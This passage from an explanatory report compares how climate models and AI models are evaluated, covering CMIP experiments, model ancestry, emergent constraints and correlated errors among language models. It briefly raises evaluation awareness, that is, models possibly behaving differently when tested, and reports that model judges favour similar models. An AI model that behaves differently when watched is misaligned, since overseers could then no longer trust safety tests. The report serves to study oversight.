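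So far, internal evidence has mostly affected how much confidence to place in behavioural tests. According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety. Behavioural evidence led to a more visible change of judgement. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests.

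### What reviewers think of the methods

Recent reviews treat interpretability as promising but not yet dependable enough to be the sole basis for safety decisions. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for detecting the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. In a safety assessment, such an explanation could be worse than none if it led a developer to stop looking for failures.

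Orgad and colleagues point to weaknesses in how researchers test the methods. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next word, while people use language models to write long passages. Many also lack careful comparisons with simpler alternatives. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful in practice, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

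Barez is an author of both these reviews and of the paper by Lee and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be. Two Berkeley statisticians, Sanchez and Yu (2026), reach a similar judgement in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, which grades methods on five levels of evidence. They find that several methods for language models have trouble meeting particular levels, while a method based on decision trees does well in biology, where researchers could compare its findings with the published literature and have experts review them without knowing which candidates were decoys. Sanchez and Yu also observe that researchers often validate an interpretation method on a handful of examples, though they have long tested ordinary predictive models on dozens of datasets.

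Wider testing is difficult because most of these methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies usually keep private for their most capable models. Outside researchers can repeat a behavioural test on any model they can query, but they generally can't check whether a company has correctly labelled the features it reports in a system card.

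## Comparing many models under one protocol

Tracing a fault through one climate model is slow, and the result describes only that model. Climate scientists therefore also use model intercomparison, in which many groups run the same experiments and report the results in a common format. They have done this through CMIP for three decades and have met several problems that organisers of AI comparisons are likely to face too.

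### The five entry experiments

Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*, list five experiments that every group had to run before its model could take part in CMIP6:

| Experiment | What the group does | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere only | Prescribes the observed sea surface temperature and sea ice of 1979–2014 | 36 years |
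| Control | Holds conditions fixed at those of 1850 | 500 years |
| Abrupt quadrupling | Suddenly multiplies carbon dioxide by four, then holds it there | 150 years |
| Gradual increase | Raises carbon dioxide by 1 per cent a year | 150 years |
| Historical | Applies the changes in greenhouse gases, aerosols, land use, sunlight and volcanoes from 1850 to 2014 | 165 years |

These add up to about 1,000 simulated years. The organisers want the first four to change as little as possible between rounds of CMIP so that scientists can compare new models with old ones. The historical run changes more because researchers keep revising their estimates of past conditions.

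The control run is needed as a baseline because a model's climate can drift slowly even when nothing outside it changes. Groups start the quadrupling run from a point in the control run, then continue the control run for at least as long as the quadrupling run lasts. If the control run warms by 0.2°C and the quadrupling run warms by 5.2°C over the same period, scientists attribute 5.0°C to the carbon dioxide.

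Groups can then choose among more specialised comparisons. The organisers accepted 21 of these for CMIP6, with about 190 experiments and 40,000 simulated years in total. For each comparison, they required commitments from about eight modelling centres to run the most important experiments. Many centres could not run all the experiments, and some said that CMIP's schedule had begun to distort how they developed their models.

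### What a shared shock reveals

The experiment that abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide is unrealistic, so there are no observations to score the results against. It is useful because it makes the same large change in every model and keeps everything else fixed.

Models A and B from the earlier example both matched a past warming of 1.0°C, because B was more sensitive but had a weaker forcing. Quadrupling is two doublings, so at 4 W/m² each, both models now get a forcing of 8 W/m². As a planet warms, it sends more heat to space, and the imbalance *N* between incoming and outgoing energy shrinks:

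$$N = F - \frac{T}{S}$$

As before, the imbalance *N* is *F* − *T*/*S*, where *F* is the forcing, *T* is the warming so far and *S* is the eventual warming per watt per square metre. After 3°C of warming, A's imbalance has fallen to 8 − 3/0.5 = 2 W/m², but B's has fallen only to 8 − 3/0.8 = 4.25 W/m². Scientists plot *N* against *T* for each simulated year and extend a straight line to where *N* is zero, which is 4.0°C for A and 6.4°C for B. Halving these gives climate sensitivities of 2.0°C and 3.2°C, a difference that the match with past warming had hidden.

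The line bends somewhat in real models, so the result is an estimate. But the line also separates two reasons why models differ. Its starting point, where *T* is zero, gives the forcing, which varies a little between models because their radiation codes differ. Its slope gives the response.

Eyring and colleagues regretted that earlier rounds had not measured the forcing from aerosols and other influences more carefully, which made it harder to explain why models responded differently. They strongly encouraged but did not require CMIP6 groups to make short extra runs to measure this forcing.

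As with the El Niño comparison, scientists still need observations or other evidence to tell which model is closer to the real climate.

### Common inputs and a public archive

CMIP also supplies the forcing data for the historical run. If each group chose its own data, the results would better reflect uncertainty about the past, but a difference between two models might come from their inputs. Eyring and colleagues therefore strongly preferred that all groups use the same data and left alternative data to separate experiments.

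Groups submit their output to a public archive in an agreed file format, with standard labels and a description of the model. For CMIP6, the organisers hoped that software would evaluate each simulation as soon as it arrived. Hassler and colleagues report that this never fully worked. The software was feasible, but some centres did not manage to follow the format they had all accepted, and even trivial departures from it could stop automatic processing.

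The effort still produced much better evaluation software, which scientists run on the archive themselves. But the failure is a warning for AI, where developers have not even agreed on a common format.

### Too many differences at once

In 1979, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which says that to understand cause and effect, modelers should make no more than one change to a model at a time. O'Loughlin points out that comparisons such as CMIP break this rule. The models differ in their grids, parameterizations and tuning, and nobody chose these differences systematically. If two models differ in 20 respects, any one or combination of these could explain why their results differ.

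Knowledge about the models is also scattered. How a group tuned its model is mostly known only to that group, and an outside scientist may find it easier to average 30 results than to explain why they disagree.

O'Loughlin nevertheless argues that comparisons can locate errors. AMIP led to 26 diagnostic projects. Several of them, including Gleckler and colleagues' study of clouds and ocean heat, identified sources of error by starting with a suspected cause and testing it.

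### The CMIP6 models that warmed too much

Hassler and colleagues say that benchmarking should give users consistent information about climate models rather than identify the best one, because a model that suits one region or question may not suit another. The IPCC's usual practice long fitted this view. It averaged the models' projections and treated them as equally valid, an approach known as model democracy.

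CMIP6 made that hard to defend. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), an article by climate scientists, 18 per cent of the models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. The IPCC combined several kinds of evidence and put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Studies had found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age, such as CESM2, had trouble simulating that too. RealClimate cautions that it is misleading to say CMIP6 as a whole "runs hot", because only a subset of the models is too sensitive.

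For global temperature, the IPCC stopped relying on the raw spread of the models. It combined studies that had constrained the projections with observed warming and a much simpler climate model set to the assessed sensitivity. Lee, Marotzke and colleagues (2021), in *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth report, give both sets of results for the warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100:

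| Emissions | Raw CMIP6 range (°C) | IPCC's very likely range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6–2.0 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Intermediate | 1.4–3.0 | 1.2–2.6 |
| High | 2.2–4.7 | 2.0–3.7 |
| Very high | 2.7–5.7 | 2.4–4.8 |

The IPCC lacked comparable evidence for many other quantities, such as changes in El Niño, so it used the CMIP6 projections and expert judgement. It also presented many maps by level of global warming instead of by date. One model might reach 2°C in 2040 and another in 2060, but both can contribute to a map of rainfall in a world 2°C warmer. This keeps the regional information from the hot models. It doesn't show when the 2°C will arrive, and a climate that reached 2°C quickly may differ from one that reached it slowly.

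For studies that need projections for particular dates, the Carbon Brief article suggests a simple screen based on transient climate response. This is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1 per cent a year, has doubled, which takes about 70 years. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2°C closely reproduces the IPCC's global temperatures but discards 40 per cent of the models. Some of the discarded models might be good at projecting other things, such as drought in the North American southwest, where projections are largely unrelated to a model's sensitivity.

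*How to judge a model beauty contest?*, an essay on the dispute, accepts this screen as a stopgap but objects to it as a lasting rule. If other evidence fixed the amount of global warming in advance, the models would only add regional detail, and nobody would have explained why some of them project too much warming. Developers might also tune their models to pass, which could favour a poor but adjustable cloud formula over a sounder one. The essay instead proposes minimum standards on several measures, so that developers gain nothing by perfecting one score. This seems the better long-term rule, although someone would still have to choose the measures and the standards.

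In a 2022 letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*, Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues took the opposite side. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) also argues that high-sensitivity simulations remain valuable for exploring what would happen if warming were very strong. The Carbon Brief article also supports keeping the hot models for studies of unlikely but severe outcomes, but argues that CMIP6 contains so many of them that they distort the average.

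### Weighting models by performance and independence

A less drastic option than discarding models is to give them different weights. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, gave model *i* the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}$$

Here *D* is the model's distance from observations, and *S* (no longer the response to forcing) is its distance from another model. The constants *σ* set how quickly the weights change with distance. The top of the fraction raises the weight of a model that performs well, and the bottom lowers the weight of a model that has near-copies.

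Suppose two identical models project 5°C of warming and a third, very different model projects 3°C. The plain average is 4.3°C. If all three perform equally well, the formula gives each of the identical models half the weight of the third, so the average falls to 4.0°C. If the identical models are also further from observations, with *D* equal to *σ*<sub>D</sub> while the third model's *D* is half that, the average falls to about 3.6°C.

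Brunner and colleagues scored 33 CMIP6 models on five measures, including the pattern and year-to-year variability of temperature and air pressure. The fifth measure, the recent warming trend, was the most closely related to future warming. But the trend varied about as much between runs of a single model that differed only by chance as it did between different models, so using it alone would have favoured models that matched the real trend by luck. Weighting the models lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century under very high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7°C.

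They tested the method by treating CMIP5 models in turn as the real world and predicting each one's simulated future. In this perfect-model test, weighting improved the predictions by about 17 per cent on average. This is encouraging, but the real climate is a harder test because CMIP5 models share code with their CMIP6 successors, and so may share errors with them that are absent from nature.

### Agreement and shared ancestry

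Scientists often trust a result more when many models agree on it. For instance, if models with different faults all project that the Arctic will warm faster than the rest of the world, no single fault is likely to explain the projection. The inference is weaker if the models share faults.

A standard formula shows how quickly it weakens. If the errors of any two models have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* models are worth only

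$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when someone averages them. With 24 models and a correlation of just 0.09, the answer is about 8. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 11. By comparing the output of 24 CMIP3 models, Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that these were equivalent to about 8 independent models.

Much of the dependence comes from shared code. A group can take another centre's model, change parts of it and give it a new name. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) reconstructed a family tree of 167 models from published descriptions, since few groups publish their source code. They sorted the models into 14 families, which Kuma (2023) reduced to 12 in a later version of the work. Three families supplied about 70 per cent of the model versions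 in CMIP6, up from about half in CMIP3. These families are large partly because their code was easy to obtain, which is not evidence that the code is right.

Models with a common ancestor often behave alike. For example, all the CMIP6 models descended from the UK Met Office's HadAM had above-average climate sensitivity, although sensitivity varied widely within the two largest families. Average sensitivity rose by 0.47°C between CMIP5 and CMIP6. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by ancestry, the rise shrank to 0.06°C, so the CMIP6 average may have been higher partly because it included several versions of the same high-sensitivity models. But the same weighting widened the difference between CMIP5 and CMIP6 in the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

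How much models' shared ancestry matters depends on the question. Lee, Marotzke and colleagues report that reducing the weight of CMIP5 models with shared components changed the average and range of projected global warming by much less than 0.1°C, but substantially affected how far the models seemed to agree about El Niño.

Kuma and colleagues point out that two models can produce similar output either because they share code or because both are close to the truth. A formula that penalises similarity, such as the one Brunner and colleagues used, may therefore penalise models for being accurate.

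### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI researchers compare language models on public leaderboards, which test many models on the same questions. Some leaderboards also publish each model's answer to each question, so researchers can check whether the models fail independently.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models using their multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree simply because they are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

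| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement found | 42% | 60% |

Shared ancestry explains part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where developers disclose how their models are built, a shared basic architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and a shared developer by about 7. When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 per cent of such cases, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related.

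More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

There are less worrying explanations for some of this. The baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of a well-written exam. Answer keys also contain mistakes. If 5 per cent of the key were wrong, two perfect models would be marked wrong on exactly those questions and would agree on every one. Such mistakes make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, so they could produce part of the trend with accuracy. For a comparison with people, Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found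 that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

Shared errors matter most when one model marks another's work. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60. Both are right on 55 questions, only the weaker model is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 5 of those 15 questions, the judge accepts 60 answers in total, which happens to equal the weaker model's true score. If they give the same wrong answer on 9, it accepts 64. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation for models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favoured models similar to themselves.

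A developer who uses a second model to check the first should therefore not treat the models' agreement as two independent opinions. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and models have since become far more capable. If the trend has continued, the best current models share even more of their remaining mistakes.

### What AI comparisons have and lack

| Ingredient | CMIP | Comparisons of general AI models |
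|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Every model runs the entry experiments | Many common benchmarks, but developers largely choose which results to report |
| Common conditions | All groups should use the same historical inputs | The same questions, though prompts, tools and computing time can differ |
| Common shocks | Two standard carbon dioxide experiments | Separate studies, with no standing set that every developer runs |
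| Public archive | Detailed output in a standard format | Individual answers on some leaderboards |
| Internals | Detailed states of the simulated climate, but rarely the code | Weights for open models, but usually not for the most capable ones |

Joint tests by government institutes are designed differently from CMIP. In late 2024, for example, the UK and US AI safety institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. When two institutes test one model, they learn whether their methods give consistent results. To learn how models differ, they would have to run the same tests on many models and publish the outputs.

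Common shocks would be the easiest of the missing ingredients to add. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly. Testers then add a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to every question, and one model falls to 85 per cent while the other falls to 50. That difference was not visible in the original scores, just as the difference between climate models A and B was not visible in their simulations of past warming. If every developer ran the same few such experiments on each new model, researchers could track how the response changes from one generation to the next, as climate scientists do with the quadrupling run.

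A fixed set of questions would not stay useful as long as a fixed climate experiment, because the questions may end up in a language model's training data. Testers would have to keep the type of change constant and write new questions. Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem, since modellers can tune a model towards a chosen climate sensitivity, as the Max Planck group did.

A common test of AI models' internals would be much harder to design. Quantities in CMIP's archive, such as humidity, mean the same thing in every climate model. A unit in one neural network has no obvious counterpart in another, so researchers cannot make the same internal change to both the way climate modellers can quadruple carbon dioxide in every model.

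Some recent work suggests that networks may have more in common than this implies. Kim and colleagues cite two studies. In one, from 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between different models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that models use to represent text). In the other, Wolfram and Schein found consistent activations at similar depths in several networks. Kim and colleagues think such similarities may help explain the shared errors. The similarities might also let researchers run one internal test on several networks, but the researchers would still have to check that the matching states do the same job in each.

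## Emergent constraints and the dispute over them

CMIP can show how much climate models' projections differ, but not which to trust. Climate scientists try to use these differences through emergent constraints. They look for something measurable today that varies across models in step with a projection, then measure it in the real world and work out which projection corresponds to the measured value. They call the relation emergent because it appears only across a group of models.

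Such a relation would help evaluators decide which errors matter. Notz found that an error in the yearly swing of Arctic ice is a poor guide to how fast a model will lose ice. Researchers have published at least 19 emergent constraints for climate sensitivity alone, but many weakened or disappeared when newer models arrived.

### From a fitted line to a projection

Let *x* be the measurable quantity in each model and *y* the same model's projection. Scientists usually fit a straight line across the models:

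$$y_i = a + b\,x_i + e_i$$

They choose the intercept *a* and slope *b* that make the sum of the squared residuals *e* as small as possible. With *M* models, the typical size of a residual is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i-a-b\,x_i)^2}$$

Putting the observed value *x*₀ into the line gives the estimate *a* + *bx*₀. This estimate can be wrong because the real world, like the models, may lie off the line by about *s*. It can also be wrong because the observation has an error *σ*<sub>x</sub>, which the slope multiplies by *b*. If these two errors are independent, their squares add:

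$$\sigma=\sqrt{s^2+b^2\sigma_x^2}$$

Suppose the intercept is 1.5, the slope is 3, the observation is 0.5 ± 0.1 and the residual is 0.5. The estimate is 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.0. Its uncertainty is the square root of 0.5² + (3 × 0.1)², or about 0.58. If *y* were climate sensitivity, the result would be 3.0 ± 0.58°C.

The fitted line is itself uncertain, because a different set of models would give a slightly different one. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, include this by adding another term under the square root:

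$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{M}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right)$$

With 16 models and an observation equal to the models' average, the uncertainty in the example rises only from 0.58 to 0.60. If the observation is two standard deviations from that average, the uncertainty rises to 0.65. The line is least reliable at the edge of the models' range, where the observation falls if most of the models share a bias.

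The method narrows a projection more when the correlation *r* between *x* and *y* is stronger. Even with a perfect observation, the remaining spread is roughly √(1 − *r*²) times the original. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 44 per cent of the spread, but a correlation of 0.5 leaves 87 per cent, so a relation can be real and still be of little use.

### Snow in spring

The first emergent constraint to hold up across several generations of models concerns snow. Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts some of it, the darker ground absorbs more heat and the warming increases. The strength of this feedback varies nearly threefold across models.

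In 2006, Hall and Qu pointed out that the snow-albedo feedback also operates every spring, when northern snow retreats and the exposed land warms faster. Across the models they examined, the strength of the feedback in spring closely tracked its strength under long-term climate change. Satellites can measure the spring feedback. If they show that the share of sunlight the land reflects falls by 0.9 percentage points for each degree of spring warming, while a model gives 0.6, that model probably underestimates the feedback over the coming century too.

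Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, report that the relation is strong and linear in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. The relation has probably held up because *x* and *y* are nearly the same quantity, one measured over a season and the other over a century. Choosing such a close match limits the constraint to one feedback. It can reduce the uncertainty about warming over northern land, but global climate sensitivity depends much more on clouds.

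### Temperature swings and climate sensitivity

In 2018, Cox, Huntingford and Williamson proposed a constraint on climate sensitivity itself. They derived the relation from a simple theory before looking for it in the models. The theory treats the Earth's surface as a single box with heat capacity *C*:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=Q(t)-\lambda T$$

Here *T* is the departure from the average temperature, *Q* is the forcing and *λ* is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide exerts a forcing *Q*<sub>2×</sub> and eventually warms the planet by *Q*<sub>2×</sub>/*λ*, so a planet with a smaller *λ* is more sensitive.

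Weather gives the temperature random pushes of typical size *σ*<sub>Q</sub>. On a sensitive planet there is only a weak pull back to the average, so the temperature wanders further and returns more slowly. Both effects are visible in yearly temperatures. The theory gives their standard deviation *σ*<sub>T</sub> and the correlation *α* between one year and the next:

$$\sigma_T^2=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{2\lambda C},\qquad -\ln\alpha=\frac{\lambda}{C}$$

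Dividing one by the square root of the other removes the heat capacity:

$$\Psi=\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln\alpha}}=\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt2\,\lambda},\qquad \text{so}\qquad \text{ECS}=\sqrt2\,\frac{Q_{2\times}}{\sigma_Q}\,\Psi$$

If *Q*<sub>2×</sub> and *σ*<sub>Q</sub> are about the same in every model, climate sensitivity should be proportional to Ψ, which anyone can calculate from a temperature record.

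Cox and colleagues took 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre, and found a correlation of 0.77. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, report an intercept of 1.23, a slope of 12.06 and a residual of 0.59 for the line. The observed Ψ was 0.13 ± 0.016, which gives an estimate of 1.23 + 12.06 × 0.13 = 2.8°C, with an uncertainty of about 0.6°C. Most earlier constraints had pointed to higher values.

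Critics soon questioned the theory. Cox and colleagues had removed a straight-line trend from each 55-year stretch of the record to isolate the random fluctuations. Other researchers showed that this leaves in some of the response to volcanoes and greenhouse gases. Cox and colleagues conceded the point but replied that a forcing common to all the models helps, because sensitive models also respond more strongly to volcanoes. Critics also objected that a one-box model poorly describes a planet with a deep ocean. The defenders derived a nearly straight relation from a two-box model as well, but Annan and colleagues (2020) found that the relation was no longer straight when a deep ocean was added.

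A bigger problem was that the relationship weakened in the newer models. In Schlund and colleagues' analysis, Ψ statistically accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in sensitivity among CMIP5 models but only 1 per cent among CMIP6 models. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), a team that included all three scientists who proposed the original constraint, investigated why in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*. With their own selection of models, the correlation fell from 0.66 in CMIP5 to 0.31 in CMIP6, and averaged only 0.18 when they picked at random among each CMIP6 model's runs.

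They traced the change to the random pushes. In CMIP5, the size of the pushes was almost unrelated to sensitivity, with a correlation of −0.09. In CMIP6 the correlation was −0.58, so the more sensitive models tended to have weaker pushes. Since Ψ is proportional to *σ*<sub>Q</sub>/*λ*, halving both *λ* and *σ*<sub>Q</sub> doubles a model's sensitivity but leaves Ψ unchanged.

To test this explanation, Williamson and colleagues built a simple box-model copy of each climate model. The copies reproduced the correlations in both generations reasonably well when each had its own *σ*<sub>Q</sub>. When they all had the same *σ*<sub>Q</sub>, the CMIP6 copies mostly showed a much stronger correlation than the real CMIP6 models. This is good evidence that differences in the random pushes weakened the constraint.

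They also recovered a strong relation in both generations by using Ψ/*σ*<sub>Q</sub> in place of Ψ. This result is weaker than it looks because they calculated *σ*<sub>Q</sub> from *λ*, which they had taken from the same carbon dioxide experiment that gives each model's sensitivity. Dividing by *σ*<sub>Q</sub> puts *λ* on both sides of the comparison, so some correlation would appear anyway. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that no one can yet measure *σ*<sub>Q</sub> in the real world well enough to use this relation as a constraint. No one has explained why the pushes are related to sensitivity in CMIP6.

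The theory may still describe each model fairly well. But a constraint also relies on the assumption that models differ from one another in only one respect, which physics does not guarantee.

### Searching until something correlates

Cox and colleagues started from a theory, but others have searched model output for anything that correlates with climate sensitivity, and a long enough search will almost certainly find something. If a researcher tests five quantities that are unrelated to sensitivity and to each other at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With 50 quantities it is 92 per cent. Chance correlations can also build up in the literature without a deliberate search, because scientists publish the correlations they find and seldom report the ones they looked for and did not find.

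Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, argue that nobody can count all these attempts, so formal significance tests are of little help. They recommend asking whether a constraint works for the reason its authors gave. Climate sensitivity is approximately a sum of terms *T*<sub>j</sub>, one for each feedback and one for the forcing, so its correlation with any quantity *x* splits up in the same way:

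$$\text{corr}(x,\text{ECS})=\sum_j\frac{\sigma(T_j)}{\sigma(\text{ECS})}\,\text{corr}(x,T_j)$$

Suppose a correlation of 0.6 is the sum of 0.5 from the sunlight that clouds reflect, 0.2 from snow and ice, and −0.1 from everything else. That would fit an explanation based on low clouds. If clouds contributed 0.2 and snow and ice 0.5, the total would be the same, but the explanation would be doubtful. Caldwell and colleagues generally required the largest term to be at least twice any other.

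They applied this test to 19 published constraints and checked whether the correlations held in other sets of models. Four constraints seemed credible and six did not. Another six had no explanation clear enough to test, and the remaining three, including Cox and colleagues', were ambiguous.

Five of the constraints dated from before CMIP5, so they could not have been fitted to CMIP5 models. Four of the five lost their strong correlation in CMIP5. One of those four was based on the idea that a planet whose temperature changes more between summer and winter should also warm more from carbon dioxide. Its correlation with climate sensitivity was 0.4 in CMIP1, −0.36 in CMIP3 and 0.35 in CMIP5.

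A test like this can also reject a good constraint because of an unlucky set of models. Caldwell and colleagues at first excluded models whose feedbacks they could not calculate accurately. When they put these models back, the correlation for one constraint on low clouds weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and the correlation for another rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The correlations for the other 17 constraints hardly changed.

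### Eleven constraints and a new generation of models

CMIP6 provided a cleaner test, because researchers had published all the constraints before its results were available. Schlund and colleagues recalculated 11 of them with the same software for both generations of models. The table lists the earlier verdicts and *R*², the share of the variation in climate sensitivity that each quantity statistically accounts for.

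| Quantity measured today | *R*² in CMIP5 | *R*² in CMIP6 | Verdict of Caldwell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of low tropical clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 | Credible |
| Seasonal response of low cloud amount to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | Credible |
| Large-scale mixing of the lower tropical air | 0.28 | 0.03 | Credible |
| Small-scale mixing of the lower tropical air | 0.13 | 0.12 | Not credible |
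| Sum of the two kinds of mixing | 0.41 | 0.16 | Not credible |
| Temperature swings (Ψ) | 0.31 | 0.01 | Ambiguous |
| Southern edge of the tropical circulation | 0.18 | under 0.01 | Ambiguous |
| Difference in cloud cover between the tropics and southern mid-latitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 | Untestable |
| Error in the humidity profile | 0.08 | 0.05 | Untestable |
| Excess rain over the southeastern tropical Pacific | 0.33 | under 0.01 | Untestable |
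| Difference in humidity errors north and south of the equator | 0.24 | 0.06 | Not assessed |

*R*² fell from CMIP5 to CMIP6 for 10 of the 11 constraints. Eight were significant at the 5 per cent level in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. The slope for the humidity profile changed sign. On average, the range of climate sensitivity that the constraints allowed widened by 51 per cent, and the best estimate rose by 12 per cent.

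Five significant results out of 11 is still far more than the one or so expected by chance. Two of the three constraints in the table that Caldwell and colleagues had judged credible were significant in CMIP6, compared with three of the seven they had judged in some other way. These are too few cases to show whether having a credible mechanism helped.

The seasonal cloud response is the one constraint that improved, and the strength of its correlation depends heavily on the choice of models. With nearly the same CMIP5 models as in the original study, *R*² was 0.38. When Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models, it dropped to 0.05.

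Schlund and colleagues suggest that some of the original correlations were accidental, but they also point to a change in why models disagree. In CMIP5, models disagreed about climate sensitivity mainly because of low clouds in the subtropics, so a measurement related to those clouds could indicate a model's sensitivity. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean became an important source of disagreement too. A constraint on subtropical clouds might still be accurate for those clouds but much less informative about total warming. They therefore recommend treating most of these relations as constraints on individual processes.

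One way round this is to use a measurement that reflects all the feedbacks together, such as recent global warming. In 2020, Tokarska and colleagues tested such a constraint on the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, and got similar results from CMIP5 and CMIP6. But recent warming also depends on aerosol forcing, which allowed the models in Kiehl's study to match past warming with very different sensitivities.

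### Winds and rain

Constraints on regional climate have had an equally mixed record. Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021) retested three of them in *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate*.

The most successful constraint concerns the belt of strong westerly winds around Antarctica in winter. Models that place this belt too close to the equator tend to move it further towards the pole as the climate warms. This relation accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in the shift among CMIP5 models and 25 per cent among CMIP6 models. The slopes agreed within their uncertainties, so the relation seems to be the same in both. The models projected an average shift of 1.8 degrees of latitude towards the pole, which the constraint reduced to about 0.4 degrees because the real winds are near the polar end of the models' range. The 95 per cent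 range for the constrained shift ran from roughly 3 degrees towards the pole to 2 degrees towards the equator, so a large shift is unlikely but the direction remains uncertain.

A second constraint linked the strength of large waves in the winds over the Pacific and North America to future changes in wind over the southwestern United States. The relation persisted in CMIP6, but the share of the variation in projections that it explained fell from about 30 per cent to between 9 and 15 per cent. Modellers had improved the models with the least realistic waves, which removed the extreme projections and left little spread for the constraint to narrow. This is arguably what a good constraint should lead to, although someone who saw only the lower percentage might conclude that the constraint had failed.

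The last of the three seems to have failed. In 2017, Allen and Luptowitz reported that models with a more realistic link between El Niño and rain in California projected a wetter California. They had measured that link in each model's simulation of 2006 to 2100, most of which can't be checked against observations. When Simpson and colleagues measured it over 1948 to 2014 instead, they found no significant correlation with future rainfall in either generation of models. The real link is also poorly known. The observed correlation is about 0.3, but because of chance variations in the weather, the underlying value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.51.

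A physical explanation is a good reason to take a correlation seriously, but it can't replace a test on new models. Cox and colleagues had a derivation for their constraint, which was based on temperature swings, but it weakened in the next generation of models. The wind-belt relation has appeared in three generations, although scientists still do not fully understand why it exists.

### Twenty models or eight

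The significance of a correlation depends on how many independent models it comes from. The usual test calculates

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{M-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and compares *t* with a threshold that depends on *M*. For a correlation of 0.5:

| Independent models | *t* | Threshold at the 5 per cent level | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.45 | 2.10 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.41 | 2.45 | No |

A correlation must exceed 0.44 to be statistically significant with 20 models, and 0.71 with 8. This matters because models share code. By one estimate mentioned earlier, 24 CMIP3 models are equivalent to 8 independent ones, and Caldwell and colleagues cite a study in which between a quarter and a half of the CMIP5 models examined were functionally redundant. A researcher who counts every version as a separate model can therefore report a correlation as significant when the evidence doesn't support that.

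Cox and colleagues tried to avoid this by using one model per centre. Simpson and colleagues averaged the models from each centre and found that the relations for the wind belt and the waves were still significant. These precautions are reasonable but incomplete, because centres also borrow code from one another. A new generation of models isn't fully independent either, since most of them descend from earlier ones. For the wind-belt constraint, however, Simpson and colleagues compared 22 CMIP6 models with their CMIP5 predecessors and found no significant correlation between the shifts they projected, so CMIP6 is at least a partly independent test.

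### If the real world is not another model

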